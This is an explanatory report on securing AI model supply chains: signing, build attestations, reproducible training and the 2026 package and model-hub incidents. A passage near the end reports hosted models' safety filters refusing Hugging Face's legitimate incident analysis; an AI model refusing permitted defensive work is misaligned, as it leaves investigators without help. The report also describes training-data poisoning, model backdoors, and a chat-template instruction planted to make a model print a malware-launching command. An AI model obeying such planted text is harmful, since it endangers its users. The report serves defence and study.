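Anyone can read the log, and nobody can change an old entry without being detected. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the whole log. Changing any entry would change that final hash. To prove that the log contains a particular signature, the software only has to supply the neighboring hash at each level, or about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries.

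The log helps publishers detect false signatures but doesn't prevent them. A thief who got into CycleText's account could sign a malicious model, and the log would record it, but CycleText could then find the entry and warn its users. With a stolen long-lived key, a thief could instead sign a file in private and send it to a single victim. Sigstore borrowed the idea of public logging from Certificate Transparency, a system of logs for website certificates that developers created in response to a 2011 break-in at the certificate company DigiNotar. Detection works only if publishers, or someone acting for them, watch the log. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) also points out that the log shows who signed a file but not which registry distributed it.

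### The case for signing models

Meiklejohn and colleagues, who also built a tool for signing models, argue that users of model hubs have to take almost everything on trust. In their analogy with software, the training data corresponds roughly to a program's dependencies, the training code to its source code, the training run to the build, and the finished model to the package.

Problems have already occurred at several of these points. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, fired an intern for interfering with a training run. Researchers also found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, which attackers might have used to upload models in other people's names.

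The researchers want to make tampering detectable. They don't expect to prevent all such attacks, since many depend on deception or malware, which security experts have been fighting for decades. Signing reveals tampering when someone uploads a false version in the publisher's name, or when the hub or an intruder replaces the files. It doesn't help if someone poisons the training data, because the publisher then signs the damaged model.

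Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that a lab publish a *commitment*, a short value computed from all its training data. The lab could later prove that a particular document was or wasn't in the data without revealing the rest. After a poisoning incident, customers could ask for proof that the lab had not trained on the poisoned documents, although they would still have to trust that the commitment covered all the data.

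They also consider the objections that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are still changing too fast, and that the solutions add too much overhead. Their measurements largely answer the objection about overhead. On a powerful server, hashing and signing a 30-gigabyte Llama model took about 1.5 seconds. The largest model they tried, at 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it for hashing. The smaller model's time was so short because its files fit in the server's memory. The server had to read the largest model from disk at about 1.2 gigabytes a second. At that speed, the smaller one would have taken about 25 seconds, which is still very little compared with the time it takes to download such a model.

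Signing models seems worthwhile because it takes little effort and a breach of a hub could affect many people, even though it would have stopped few of the known attacks. Most of the malicious models found on Hugging Face so far came from accounts that the attackers had created themselves, and they could have signed their uploads too. But signatures would have been useful after the July break-in at Hugging Face. A developer who had kept neither a hash nor an old copy of a model had to rely largely on the company's word that nobody had changed it. If the publisher had signed the model before uploading it, the developer could have checked for herself.

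### Who signs models today?

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest, which is a list of file hashes, with one signature covering the whole list, as in the CycleText example. The list can include datasets as well as weights and configuration files. The signature is in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage their models. They can sign with Sigstore, company certificates or ordinary keys.

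NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users check the signatures with an open-source program and NVIDIA's public certificate. NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the certificate from the same online service as the models. A company can guard against a breach of that service by saving the certificate once and reusing its own copy.

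Google's Kaggle has tried a more automatic approach. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle signed each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity, and then displayed the result of its own check. In OpenSSF's July podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI work, said that Kaggle's upload software calls the signing tool.

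Automatic signing saves publishers almost all the work, but users again have to trust the hub, because the hub confirms who the uploader is. The intruder at Hugging Face found a key for signing the company's internal identity tokens. An intruder with a similar key at a hub that vouches for its uploaders could presumably sign a fake model in any uploader's name, though the signatures would appear in Sigstore's log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes signing a model as soon as the training program saves it. If the publisher signed it then under an identity that the hub doesn't control, users could also detect changes made between training and upload.

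Maruseac did not name Hugging Face among the adopters, and there seem to be no public figures for the share of models signed this way in 2026. The next major version of the format is supposed to hold other signed statements, such as that one model is a compressed version of another, or that a model achieved a certain score on a test. The developers are still deciding how to combine these statements. If each were a line in a shared file, someone could delete an inconvenient one.

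### Records of how a package was built

CycleText's signature shows who approved the model's files, but not how CycleText made them. A *provenance attestation* is a signed statement of where, from what source and by what process an artifact was built. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, a package's attestation names the code repository, the exact commit, the automated workflow that built the package, and the date of the entry in Sigstore's log.

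The reliability of such a statement depends on who could have influenced it, so the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework defines levels for the build process.

| Build level | What it requires | Whom users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A record of how the project built the package | Whoever wrote the record |
| L2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Everyone who can influence the project's pipeline |
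| L3 | A build service that also isolates builds from each other and from the signing key | The build service, and whoever controls the source code |

The attestations built into npm meet SLSA Build Level 2. This is enough to expose an impostor who uploads a package under a misleading name, because the impostor can't get an attestation that points to the genuine project's code.

Most packages still come without attestations. PyPI introduced them to replace the old signatures (Trail of Bits, *Attestations*, 2024), and 17% of uploads in 2025 included them (PyPI, 2025). On npm, one developer checked the 50 most-downloaded packages in April 2026 and found attestations for six, two of which share a release pipeline (*I audited the top 50 npm packages*).

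### Valid records for malicious packages

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm in six minutes. These packages spread the worm that later reached Mistral's SDK and the devices of two OpenAI employees.

The attackers had proposed a change to TanStack's code the day before. One of the project's automated checks ran code from that proposal, and that code left altered files in a storage area that the release pipeline also used. When the maintainers accepted unrelated changes, the pipeline loaded the altered files. The attackers' code then used the pipeline's short-lived identity to publish the packages. The attackers did not steal any npm tokens, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*.

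Every malicious version came with a valid attestation that accurately named the right repository, workflow and branch as its source. Even if the shop had accepted only packages from TanStack's official release workflow, it would have accepted these versions.

The SLSA project wrote in its account of the attack that the packages' attestations were genuine, but that the build platform met only L2. It disputes several reports that the packages had L3 attestations. An L3 platform must prevent a build from altering stored files that another build uses and from reaching the signing credentials. The TanStack attack depended on doing both, so a platform that met L3 would have stopped it.

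The project has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion follows from the published requirements. Still, the mistake in the reports points to a practical difficulty, since users can't learn from a valid attestation how well the platform isolates its builds and have to find that out separately. On GitHub, a project can reach L3 by using a shared build procedure instead of writing its own, but its users then have to trust whoever controls that procedure.

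According to the same account, no SLSA build level covers whether a project has set up its automated checks safely, and the attackers got in through an unsafe setup. The build levels also don't cover whether the code itself is safe. If someone uses a stolen account to add malicious code to a project, an L3 platform will still build it and accurately record how it was built. A separate part of SLSA, the Source Track, records whether anyone reviewed a change, and users can require that record as well.

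In a second attack, on June 1, attackers took over a GitHub account and used an existing pipeline to publish malware in 32 of Red Hat's npm packages, again with valid attestations, according to getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat*. A rule that accepted only reviewed code might have stopped this attack, but better isolation probably would not have, because the pipeline built the code that the attackers gave it.

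TanStack could have noticed the attack from its failed release runs. The malware broke the project's tests, so both runs failed even though the packages had already gone out. The SLSA project recommends an alert whenever a failed run publishes something. This is sensible and takes little effort, but a more careful attacker would make sure the tests passed. TanStack's own systems did not raise an alarm, but outside researchers spotted the malware within about 20 minutes and told TanStack. Someone who independently rebuilt the packages from the source code would also have got different files. The next section covers this approach.

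GitHub, which also owns npm, has since made this kind of attack harder. Automated checks that run untrusted code can no longer alter the shared storage area, according to Ose and Steindler (2026) in *阻断针对npm和GitHub Actions的供应链攻击*, a Chinese version of a GitHub post. Projects on npm can also turn on staged publishing, which holds each new version in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity (The Hacker News, *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks*). This would have held back TanStack's 84 malicious versions, unless a maintainer had approved them without checking them. It helps less against attackers who control the maintainers' accounts. In LiteLLM's October breach, the attackers started the release as one engineer and approved it as another.

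### When a missing attestation gives an attack away

In the March attack on LiteLLM, the attackers used a stolen token to upload their files directly to PyPI. They never ran LiteLLM's release workflow, so the files could not have had an attestation from it. PyPI notes that users can detect such releases by checking for the usual attestation.

The check would not have been practical in this case. On PyPI, attestations come with Trusted Publishers, which LiteLLM adopted only after the attack. Its genuine releases presumably had no attestations either, so a user who required one could not have installed LiteLLM. LiteLLM instead had to confirm that its earlier releases were clean by comparing them with the source code after the attack.

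Malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript package, endangered OpenAI's signing certificate. They lacked the attestations that the genuine releases had, according to AutoDoc Security Notes, a security blog. A pipeline that required the attestation would have rejected them.

| Incident in 2026 | How the attackers published | Would requiring the usual attestation have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, March | Direct upload with a stolen token | Yes |
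| LiteLLM, March | Direct upload with a stolen token | Only if earlier releases had come with attestations |
| TanStack, May | From inside the real release pipeline | No |
| Red Hat, June | Through the existing pipeline, from a stolen account | No |
| LiteLLM, October | Through the official pipeline, with stolen tokens | Probably not |

Requiring attestations would have stopped some attacks that began with a stolen publishing token, but not those in which the attackers controlled the pipeline. Requiring them still seems a good rule for the shop's most important packages. If a package has always come with an attestation from a certain workflow and a new version arrives without one, the shop should not install that version until someone finds out why.

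### What a valid signature leaves open

Someone who steals a signing key can produce the same signatures as its owner. For this reason, OpenAI replaced its apps' certificates even though it had found no malware signed with them. Sigstore leaves no permanent key to steal, but an attacker who controls the publisher's account can obtain a new certificate whenever one expires.

Signing also doesn't protect users if an attacker has already got into the system that builds the files. LiteLLM's pipeline built the infected Docker images in October. If the pipeline signed them as it signs its other images, they would have passed the check that LiteLLM recommends. An AI lab's model would likewise pass a signature check if someone altered a saved copy during training and the lab then signed the finished version.

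A model can be harmful even if nobody has broken into anything. CycleText might have unknowingly trained its sorting model on a poisoned dataset, and its signature would still be genuine. The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter could also have signed it as Open-OSS, but the signature would have proved only that the files came from Open-OSS.

The signature may also belong to a different file from the one a user runs. People who run language models on their own computers often download a compressed version that somebody else made. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, explain that the original developer's signature covers only the full-size weights. The person who compressed the model can sign the smaller file, but that signature doesn't show that the file is a faithful copy of the original, because someone who had added a backdoor could sign it too.

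Finally, a signature only protects people who check it, and most software for running models doesn't check automatically. In July 2026 Maruseac described signature checks in PyTorch as future work, and said that tools such as Ollama, which downloads and runs models on a user's own computer, still needed them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies that download models to their servers have to set up the check themselves. Red Hat sells a Kubernetes component that checks a model's signature before the program that uses the model starts.

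The shop can get most of the benefit without waiting for its suppliers. When it chooses a new version of the sorting model, it can check CycleText's signature if there is one, test the model, and then sign the complete set of files itself. Its servers would start only models with the shop's signature. This also works for models whose publishers sign nothing. A recorded hash would protect a single model equally well, but the shop would have to update the hash on every server whenever it changed the model. With signatures, the servers can keep the same rule.

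## Can a model be rebuilt to check that it is what its maker says?

Nobody seems to have rebuilt a whole large language model and got exactly the same weights. Rebuilding ordinary software is a strong check because independent developers who build the same code can catch a compromised build system that a signature would miss. But training a model with the same recipe on different hardware usually gives slightly different weights. Few makers publish their training data, and repeating the training can cost as much as the original run.

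Some smaller checks already work. The shop can repeat the compression of a downloaded model on its own machine, and researchers have repeated short training runs bit for bit on chips from different companies.

### What a rebuild adds to a signature

OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* defines a build as *reproducible* if anyone with the same source code can produce an identical copy of the finished file. Suppose CycleText publishes a small package for loading its sorting model, which it builds in its own pipeline. A university and a rival company each build the package from the public code. All three should get the same hash. If an intruder in CycleText's pipeline adds a password stealer during the build, CycleText will still sign the package, but the package's hash will differ from the other two.

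Reproducible Builds, a project that promotes the method, notes that such changes are otherwise nearly invisible because the source code is unchanged. For example, rebuilding the malicious TanStack packages elsewhere could have exposed them, even though their attestations were valid.

Build tools often write the date or the builder's folder names into the file, and developers have to remove these differences before the hashes of two builds can match. A rebuild also can't reveal malicious code that is already in the source or that comes from a compiler all the builders share.

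For a model, the "source" is the training code, data, settings and starting weights, and the "build" is the training run.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers usually store the numbers in a model in *floating point*, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. This makes the order of addition matter. In double precision, a format with about 16 digits, the sum of 10^16, −10^16 and 1 can come out as 1 or 0:

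(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) = 10^16 − 10^16 = 0

In the second line, −10^16 + 1 should be −9,999,999,999,999,999. But at this size double precision can store only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds the result to −10^16 and the 1 disappears. Models mostly use formats with fewer digits, where the same rounding happens with much smaller numbers.

Training consists largely of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training, splits a sum into parts, computes them at the same time, then adds the partial results. Different GPUs split the sum differently, and the split also changes if developers use four GPUs instead of two. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a sum of four products whose correct value is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 GPU returns 0.0020, while its L40S returns 0.

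GPUs can repeat a calculation exactly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that repeats one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and gets identical results every time. A hosted model's answers can still vary, even at the least random setting, mainly because the number of requests processed together changes the order of addition, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that separate GPUs of the same model give identical outputs if the software, number format and division of work are fixed.

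Training adds more sources of variation. Developers give a random-number generator a starting number, the *seed*, so that they can repeat its output. But Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that the same seed produces different numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. Changing the number of GPUs can also change the order of the training examples. Some software chooses between calculation methods by timing them, so a new version or a busy machine can change the choice.

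These differences start out tiny, but every training step builds on the one before. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with 4-bit numbers on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs for 200 steps. With the vendors' standard software, the training loss, a measure of prediction error, typically differed by 0.75% on educational web text (at most 13%) and by 1.19% on source code (at most 20%). An outsider who gets a different hash therefore can't tell whether the maker lied or the hardware rounded differently.

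Outsiders can't repeat the training of most models, because the makers keep at least some of the data secret. Training also takes a lot of computing power. Open-1B, the model that Donaghy and colleagues trained, has only 1.61 billion weights, yet training it took 48 powerful GPUs almost 28 days. One of those GPUs alone would need more than three and a half years.

### Getting the same bits on different machines

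Researchers have found several ways to remove the differences. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn make every machine add numbers in the same order, using RepOps, a software library that *Verde* (2025) introduced. RepOps also has to remove many smaller differences. For example, Apple GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes all other hardware do the same.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that lets each GPU add numbers in its own order and then removes the resulting differences by rounding. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits. Occasionally a value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds up and another rounds down. The trainer therefore records its rounding choices, and an auditor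 who repeats the run copies them in the close cases.

Rhyner and colleagues avoid most of the rounding. They use 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that a computer can usually add thousands of their products exactly, and exact sums come out the same in any order. Their software, CertiSum, checks whether a fast result is certain to be exact and, if not, recalculates it more carefully.

Repeating a run on an unchanged setup adds much less overhead. Rhyner and colleagues cite a slowdown of 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core. For running models, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 34%, compared with 62% for Thinking Machines Lab's version.

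| Who | What came out identical | On which hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | Training steps of Open-1B | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, by design | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Full training or fine-tuning of two small models | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor |
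| Rhyner and colleagues | 200 training steps of a model with 8 billion weights | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 12% to 61% on larger inputs |
| NVIDIA | Repeated training runs | The same setup only | 2% |
| LMSYS | Answers from a running model | Different hardware not addressed | 34% |

The slowdowns can't be compared directly because they have different baselines. Donaghy and colleagues compared Open-1B's training with highly optimized 16-bit software, whereas Rhyner and colleagues compared CertiSum with a version of itself that skips the exact sums. CertiSum seems the most promising for large models, but its test was short, at 200 steps compared with 80,957 for Open-1B.

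Repeatability can also slow individual operations. *DASH* (2026) reports that a repeatable mode for attention, a central calculation in language models, can lower throughput by up to 37.9%, and describes a schedule that makes part of it up to 1.28 times as fast.

An auditor could also imitate the original GPU, which wouldn't slow the maker down. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and add, and reproduced 100,000 random matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor with no mismatches. They haven't yet applied this to a complete model, which also contains other operations.

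Exact results would also help customers of hosted models. If a provider runs a downloadable model, an auditor could recompute one of the provider's answers and check for an exact match instead of relying on statistics. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three NVIDIA architectures, but only for one common type of layer.

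### Repeating a conversion

The easiest partial check for the shop is to reproduce a compressed model that a stranger uploaded. It can download the original, compress it with the same program and settings, and compare the hashes of the two compressed files.

Quantizing a model to compress it is easier to repeat than training because it may involve no long sums. In the 4-bit format that Rhyner and colleagues use, the program sets one scale for each group of 32 weights, based on the largest. It then rounds each scaled weight to the nearest permitted value, such as 2, 3 or 4. With a scale of 1, a weight of 2.6 becomes 3 on any machine. Some other methods first run sample texts through the model to decide how to round, so the shop would need the same texts and perhaps the same type of GPU.

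Matching hashes prove that the small file came from the large one by the stated procedure. The check requires a large download and some computing time. It isn't limited to small models, but there seem to be no published figures on how often rebuilt files match. If the hashes differ, the shop should compare the weights themselves before suspecting an attack, because some programs write their version number into the file, which changes the hash.

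Rebuilding a model can't detect a flaw in the original. It also misses weights that an attacker designed to become harmful only after quantization, since quantizing them correctly produces the same harmful file.

Developers often settle for comparing outputs. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers converted a model with 7 billion weights for use in different software. In one test, the most likely next token was the same in both versions 98.75% of the time. That is good evidence against an accidental error, but a backdoor with a rare trigger would hardly change the figure. If a conversion involves no rounding, developers could convert the file back and compare every weight.

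### Repeating a fine-tune

Suppose the shop pays a company to fine-tune its sorting model and later suspects that the company added its own examples to the training data. The shop could ask an auditor to repeat the fine-tuning with the same parent model, dataset and settings. If the resulting weights match the company's exactly, the company did what it promised.

If they don't match, Srivastava and colleagues' method can locate the first disagreement without comparing every step. Both sides save hashes of the model at regular intervals and combine them into a single hash, as Sigstore's log does. They then work back down from that hash, halving the range each time. With 1,024 saved versions, ten comparisons are enough to find the interval where the two runs first differ. A judge can repeat only that interval to see who is wrong.

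Srivastava and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. The trainer's rounding records took about 18 megabytes per step, or about 40 gigabytes for the whole fine-tune. A dishonest trainer might falsify these records to steer the result, but could only choose among models that differ in a few close rounding decisions. That seems far too little control to plant a chosen backdoor, though Srivastava and colleagues leave the full effect to future research.

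CertiSum's 200 steps show that this kind of check is feasible for much larger models. They covered about 820,000 tokens, more than the 500,000 the shop would need for 5,000 support messages of 100 tokens each.

If the shop does its own fine-tuning, it can run the job on two machines of the same type, with the same container image and seed. The machines shouldn't share credentials, so that an intruder on one can't easily reach the other. The software may still need special settings. vLLM's *Reproducibility* tells users who want to repeat a small training run exactly to uninstall one package and change several options.

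### Replaying parts of a long run

If a model took weeks to train, an auditor can repeat only part of the training. In *proof-of-learning*, a scheme researchers proposed in 2021, the maker saves versions of the model during training, called *checkpoints*, and records the data used between them. The auditor then repeats the training between some of the checkpoints. Different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the auditor accepts any result that is close enough to the saved checkpoint.

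That tolerance makes it possible to forge a proof. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, chose the intermediate models first, then adjusted training examples until each model appeared to result from training on them. This produced a valid proof with much less computation than honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found further weaknesses and concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a later scheme that also tests what the model has memorized, but its designers tested it only against individual attacks, not combinations of them.

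An auditor who can repeat the calculation exactly needs no tolerance for numerical differences. Gensyn published a hash for every step of Open-1B's training, along with the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. The checkpoints divide the run into about 810 segments. Judging by the original training time, one of the GPUs Gensyn used would take roughly a day and a half to repeat a segment, and a home computer would presumably take much longer. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps until together they have covered the whole run.

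Checking only some segments can easily miss tampering. If volunteers checked 100 segments at random and someone had tampered with five, they would have about a 48% chance of finding at least one of the five. If someone had tampered with only one, the chance would be 12%. The volunteers also rely on Gensyn's own checking program, which might have a flaw or report false matches, so an independently written program would make the audit more convincing.

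### Hardware statements and cryptographic proofs

A maker that won't share its data could train inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that signs a statement of what software it ran. If the software also records a hash of the data, customers could confirm that the promised program processed a particular dataset without seeing the data. Srivastava and colleagues say NVIDIA's H100 GPU supports this with some loss of speed, but they don't give a figure or name any model trained this way. They also warn that the guarantee fails completely if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

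A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical certificate that someone carried out a calculation correctly. It doesn't reveal the secret inputs, and relying on it doesn't require trusting the hardware. Checking a proof is easy, but producing one is extremely slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights, using a batch of only 16 images. Their own method took 6 seconds to train and audit the same step.

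A proof takes less computation if it covers less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves only LoRA fine-tuning, which changes a small set of numbers added to the model. Each step took 16.8 seconds to prove at the smaller of two settings, so 10,000 steps would take about two days. A laptop could check the final proof in less than 0.2 seconds.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles models about 100 times larger than the earlier systems in its comparison. It proves one run of the finished model instead of every training step, so longer training doesn't make the proof require more computation. But a proof about the finished model presumably wouldn't reveal extra data the maker had used during training.

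| Check | What a pass proves | Largest model shown | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the conversion | The converted file came from the original | 7 billion weights, by comparing outputs | A flaw in the original |
| Repeat the fine-tune | The weights came from the stated parent and data | 8 billion weights, for 200 steps | A flaw in the parent or the data |
| Replay segments exactly | Those segments followed the stated recipe | 1.61 billion weights | Tampering in segments that nobody replays |
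| Hardware statement | The stated software ran | None named | Everything, if a signing key leaks |
| Cryptographic proof | The stated calculation was correct | About 100 times larger than earlier systems | Anything outside the calculation |

### Has anyone rebuilt a fully open model?

Outsiders can try to rebuild fully open models, whose makers publish the data, code and checkpoints as well as the weights. The largest attempt described here is Google's work on Olmo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Amirkhanyan and colleagues started from Ai2's initial weights and repeated the main training stage, about 5.93 trillion tokens, on Google's own chips, then repeated a shorter second stage. Their model matched Ai2's on tests with text it had not trained on, but they didn't try to reproduce Ai2's model bit for bit.

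The comparison revealed an error. At one point Google's model seemed to do better than the original, but the tests showed that a data-loading fault had let it memorize text. So a rebuild that matches only approximately can still reveal a large mistake.

Rebuilding a model would probably not reveal a small, deliberate change. Google's engineers simplified the learning schedule and used a slightly different mix of data, and their results still matched the original model's. A change as small as the 250 documents in the poisoning experiments would hardly show up in a model's average performance.

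Donaghy and colleagues write that none of the earlier open models, including Olmo, are exactly reproducible. Open-1B was designed to be, and Gensyn has repeated some of its training steps. The run stopped several times for engineering reasons, and when Gensyn restarted it from a checkpoint, it compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones. But Rhyner and colleagues point out that Donaghy and colleagues don't report repeating any steps on a different number of devices, which a volunteer with one computer would need to do. There also seems to be no public record of outsiders repeating the whole run.

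Exact repeatability also lowered the model's quality. Training was so slow that Open-1B was trained on only a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and it averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo scored 31.9.

An exact audit could still rule out some attacks that testing a finished model can't. Goldwasser and colleagues describe one undetectable backdoor in which the maker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Every random number in Open-1B's training follows from a published seed, 42, so an auditor who repeated the relevant steps would notice a substitution.

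### An exact copy of a poisoned model

Rebuilding a model faithfully from poisoned data also reproduces any backdoor that the data put in the original. Open-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents, and about two-thirds of its text comes from general web pages. Gensyn relied mainly on the filters that the original collectors had applied. If someone had planted a few hundred harmful pages before the collectors gathered the data, every volunteer who checked the training would still get a perfect match, because the model did come from the published data.

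Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases. The auditor knows exactly which documents the model learned from, but nobody can read 332 million of them or reliably predict what a model will learn from them. The researchers are therefore too optimistic when they argue that an audit lets the auditor be certain which biases may be present.

Published data is most useful once somebody knows what to look for. If users discovered that a certain phrase made Open-1B misbehave, investigators could search the dataset for documents containing it, then compare checkpoints from before and after the model was trained on those documents. If the data were secret, only the maker could do this.

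## Does running AI locally reduce exposure?

The shop could also stop using the AI lab and run a downloaded model on its own servers. In this *local-first* design, the model and the user's data stay on machines the user controls. A breach at the lab could no longer expose new customer messages, and nobody at the lab could change the model that drafts the replies.

But the shop would still have to download the model and the software that runs it, so it would remain exposed to malicious packages and model files. It would also take over work that the lab does now, such as installing security fixes and keeping strangers off the server. A local setup with pinned files and no outgoing internet access is exposed to the fewest of the incidents described so far, but one that installs every update automatically isn't clearly safer than a hosted model.

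### Three setups for one assistant

Suppose the shop is choosing between three setups for the large model:

- **Hosted:** the shop sends each message to the lab, as it does now.
- **Self-updating:** the shop runs a downloaded model on its own server, which fetches the newest model and packages whenever it restarts.
- **Sealed:** the shop pins the model and packages by hash, and a firewall stops the model server from opening connections to the internet. A developer downloads new versions on another machine, tests them and copies them over.

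The table covers only the software that runs the large model or sends requests to it. The shop's website has to stay online in every setup, and a malicious package there could read the order database no matter where the model runs.

| Incident | Hosted | Self-updating | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM releases, March and October 2026 | Yes, if the shop uses LiteLLM | Yes, if the shop uses LiteLLM | Only if the shop copied in a malicious version |
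| Malicious Mistral SDK, May 2026 | Yes, for Mistral's customers | No | No |
| Customer details stolen from Mixpanel, November 2025 | Yes, for OpenAI's API customers | No | No |
| Altered instructions for Grok, 2025 | Yes, for Grok's users on X | No | No |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026, if the intruder had replaced the model | No | Yes, at the next restart | No |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | No | Only if someone chose it and ran its script on Windows | The script could not fetch the malware |
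| Transformers flaw, fixed in March 2026 | No | Yes, if a malicious model arrived before the fix | Only if the shop copied in a malicious model |

The Mixpanel theft and the changes to Grok could affect only people who used those companies' services. A shop that runs a local model also doesn't need Mistral's SDK. But it does depend on a model hub, and the self-updating server would accept whatever the hub provided.

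LiteLLM appears in both the hosted and self-updating columns because it can pass requests to local models as well as hosted ones. In March, pinning mattered more than where the software ran. The malicious releases did not affect users of LiteLLM's pinned Docker image. LiteLLM says they did not affect customers of its hosted service, LiteLLM Cloud, either.

In the sealed setup, the pins keep out malicious versions published later. If the shop had already copied in a malicious version, the malware would run, but the firewall would stop it from sending stolen passwords to the attacker. The malware could still do damage, such as deleting files, which the Mistral malware tried to do on some machines. The weak point is the developer's download machine, which needs internet access, so it should hold as few credentials as possible.

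### What the provider no longer controls

A hosted provider receives every prompt, and the shop can't check whether it deletes them. In a list of recent incidents in *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) mention a breach at the model-hosting company Fireworks that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. They also report that a number of providers weren't keeping their promise of *zero data retention* (not storing customers' prompts). The marketplace OpenRouter removed 125 endpoints it had listed with this promise.

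If the shop runs the model itself, the messages stay on its own machines. That protects them from a breach at the provider, but not from a thief who gets into those machines. The shop also has to manage its own records, because if its model server logs every message and keeps the logs for years, a thief could steal much of what a breach at the provider would have exposed.

Running a model locally also prevents unannounced changes to it. The shop can hash the weights and the chat template, keep the same version of the software that runs them, and repeat its tests after every change. It does not need the statistical tests used for hosted models, because it has the files.

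Finally, the shop no longer depends on the provider to keep the model available. A lab can retire a model, suffer an outage or refuse a request, but nobody else can withdraw a model the shop runs itself. A local server can still fail, and a small company may take longer to repair it than a lab would.

### Why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

Hugging Face needed a local model during its investigation in July. It wanted AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, reconstruct the order of events and find out which credentials the intruder had touched.

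Hugging Face first tried leading hosted models for the analysis. According to the company, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own infrastructure. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

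Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because the hosted models refused the work, but it noted a second benefit, which was that the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company's systems. Sending them to a provider would have created another copy of the secrets the company was trying to protect.

Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a capable local model before an incident. This is good advice for security teams, whose work can easily look like an attack. The case for a local model is weaker for an ordinary business, because a provider's filters are unlikely to block routine questions, such as one about a late bicycle delivery. Hugging Face also has powerful hardware and experienced staff, and its business is distributing downloadable models. The company says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

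### Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories

GLM-5.2 itself had to be downloaded, and a local model is only as trustworthy as its files. On November 26, 2026, the security project Malspark ran the Hugging Face scan mentioned earlier. Düzgün, who wrote the original report, found that all five malicious models were GGUF files, with 2,428 downloads by the next day.

The report's headline gives a figure of more than 2,400 victims, but its text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Faisal reports that a later check found 2,807 downloads. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, but the number is probably far smaller, because downloading or even loading the files wasn't enough to infect a computer.

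Two GGUF models from an account called Mir2k contained a Windows program that could steal saved passwords and record keystrokes. The attacker had put the program after each file's recorded end of the weights. Software that runs GGUF files ignores anything past that point, so the models loaded and answered normally. This wouldn't work with safetensors, whose loader rejects files with unexplained data at the end.

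The hidden program could run only if a person or an agent executed a command that the model printed, so reading the answer alone was safe. The attacker had added an instruction to the chat template for the model to begin every answer with that command. A user who copied the command into a Windows terminal and ran it would have extracted the program from the model file and started it.

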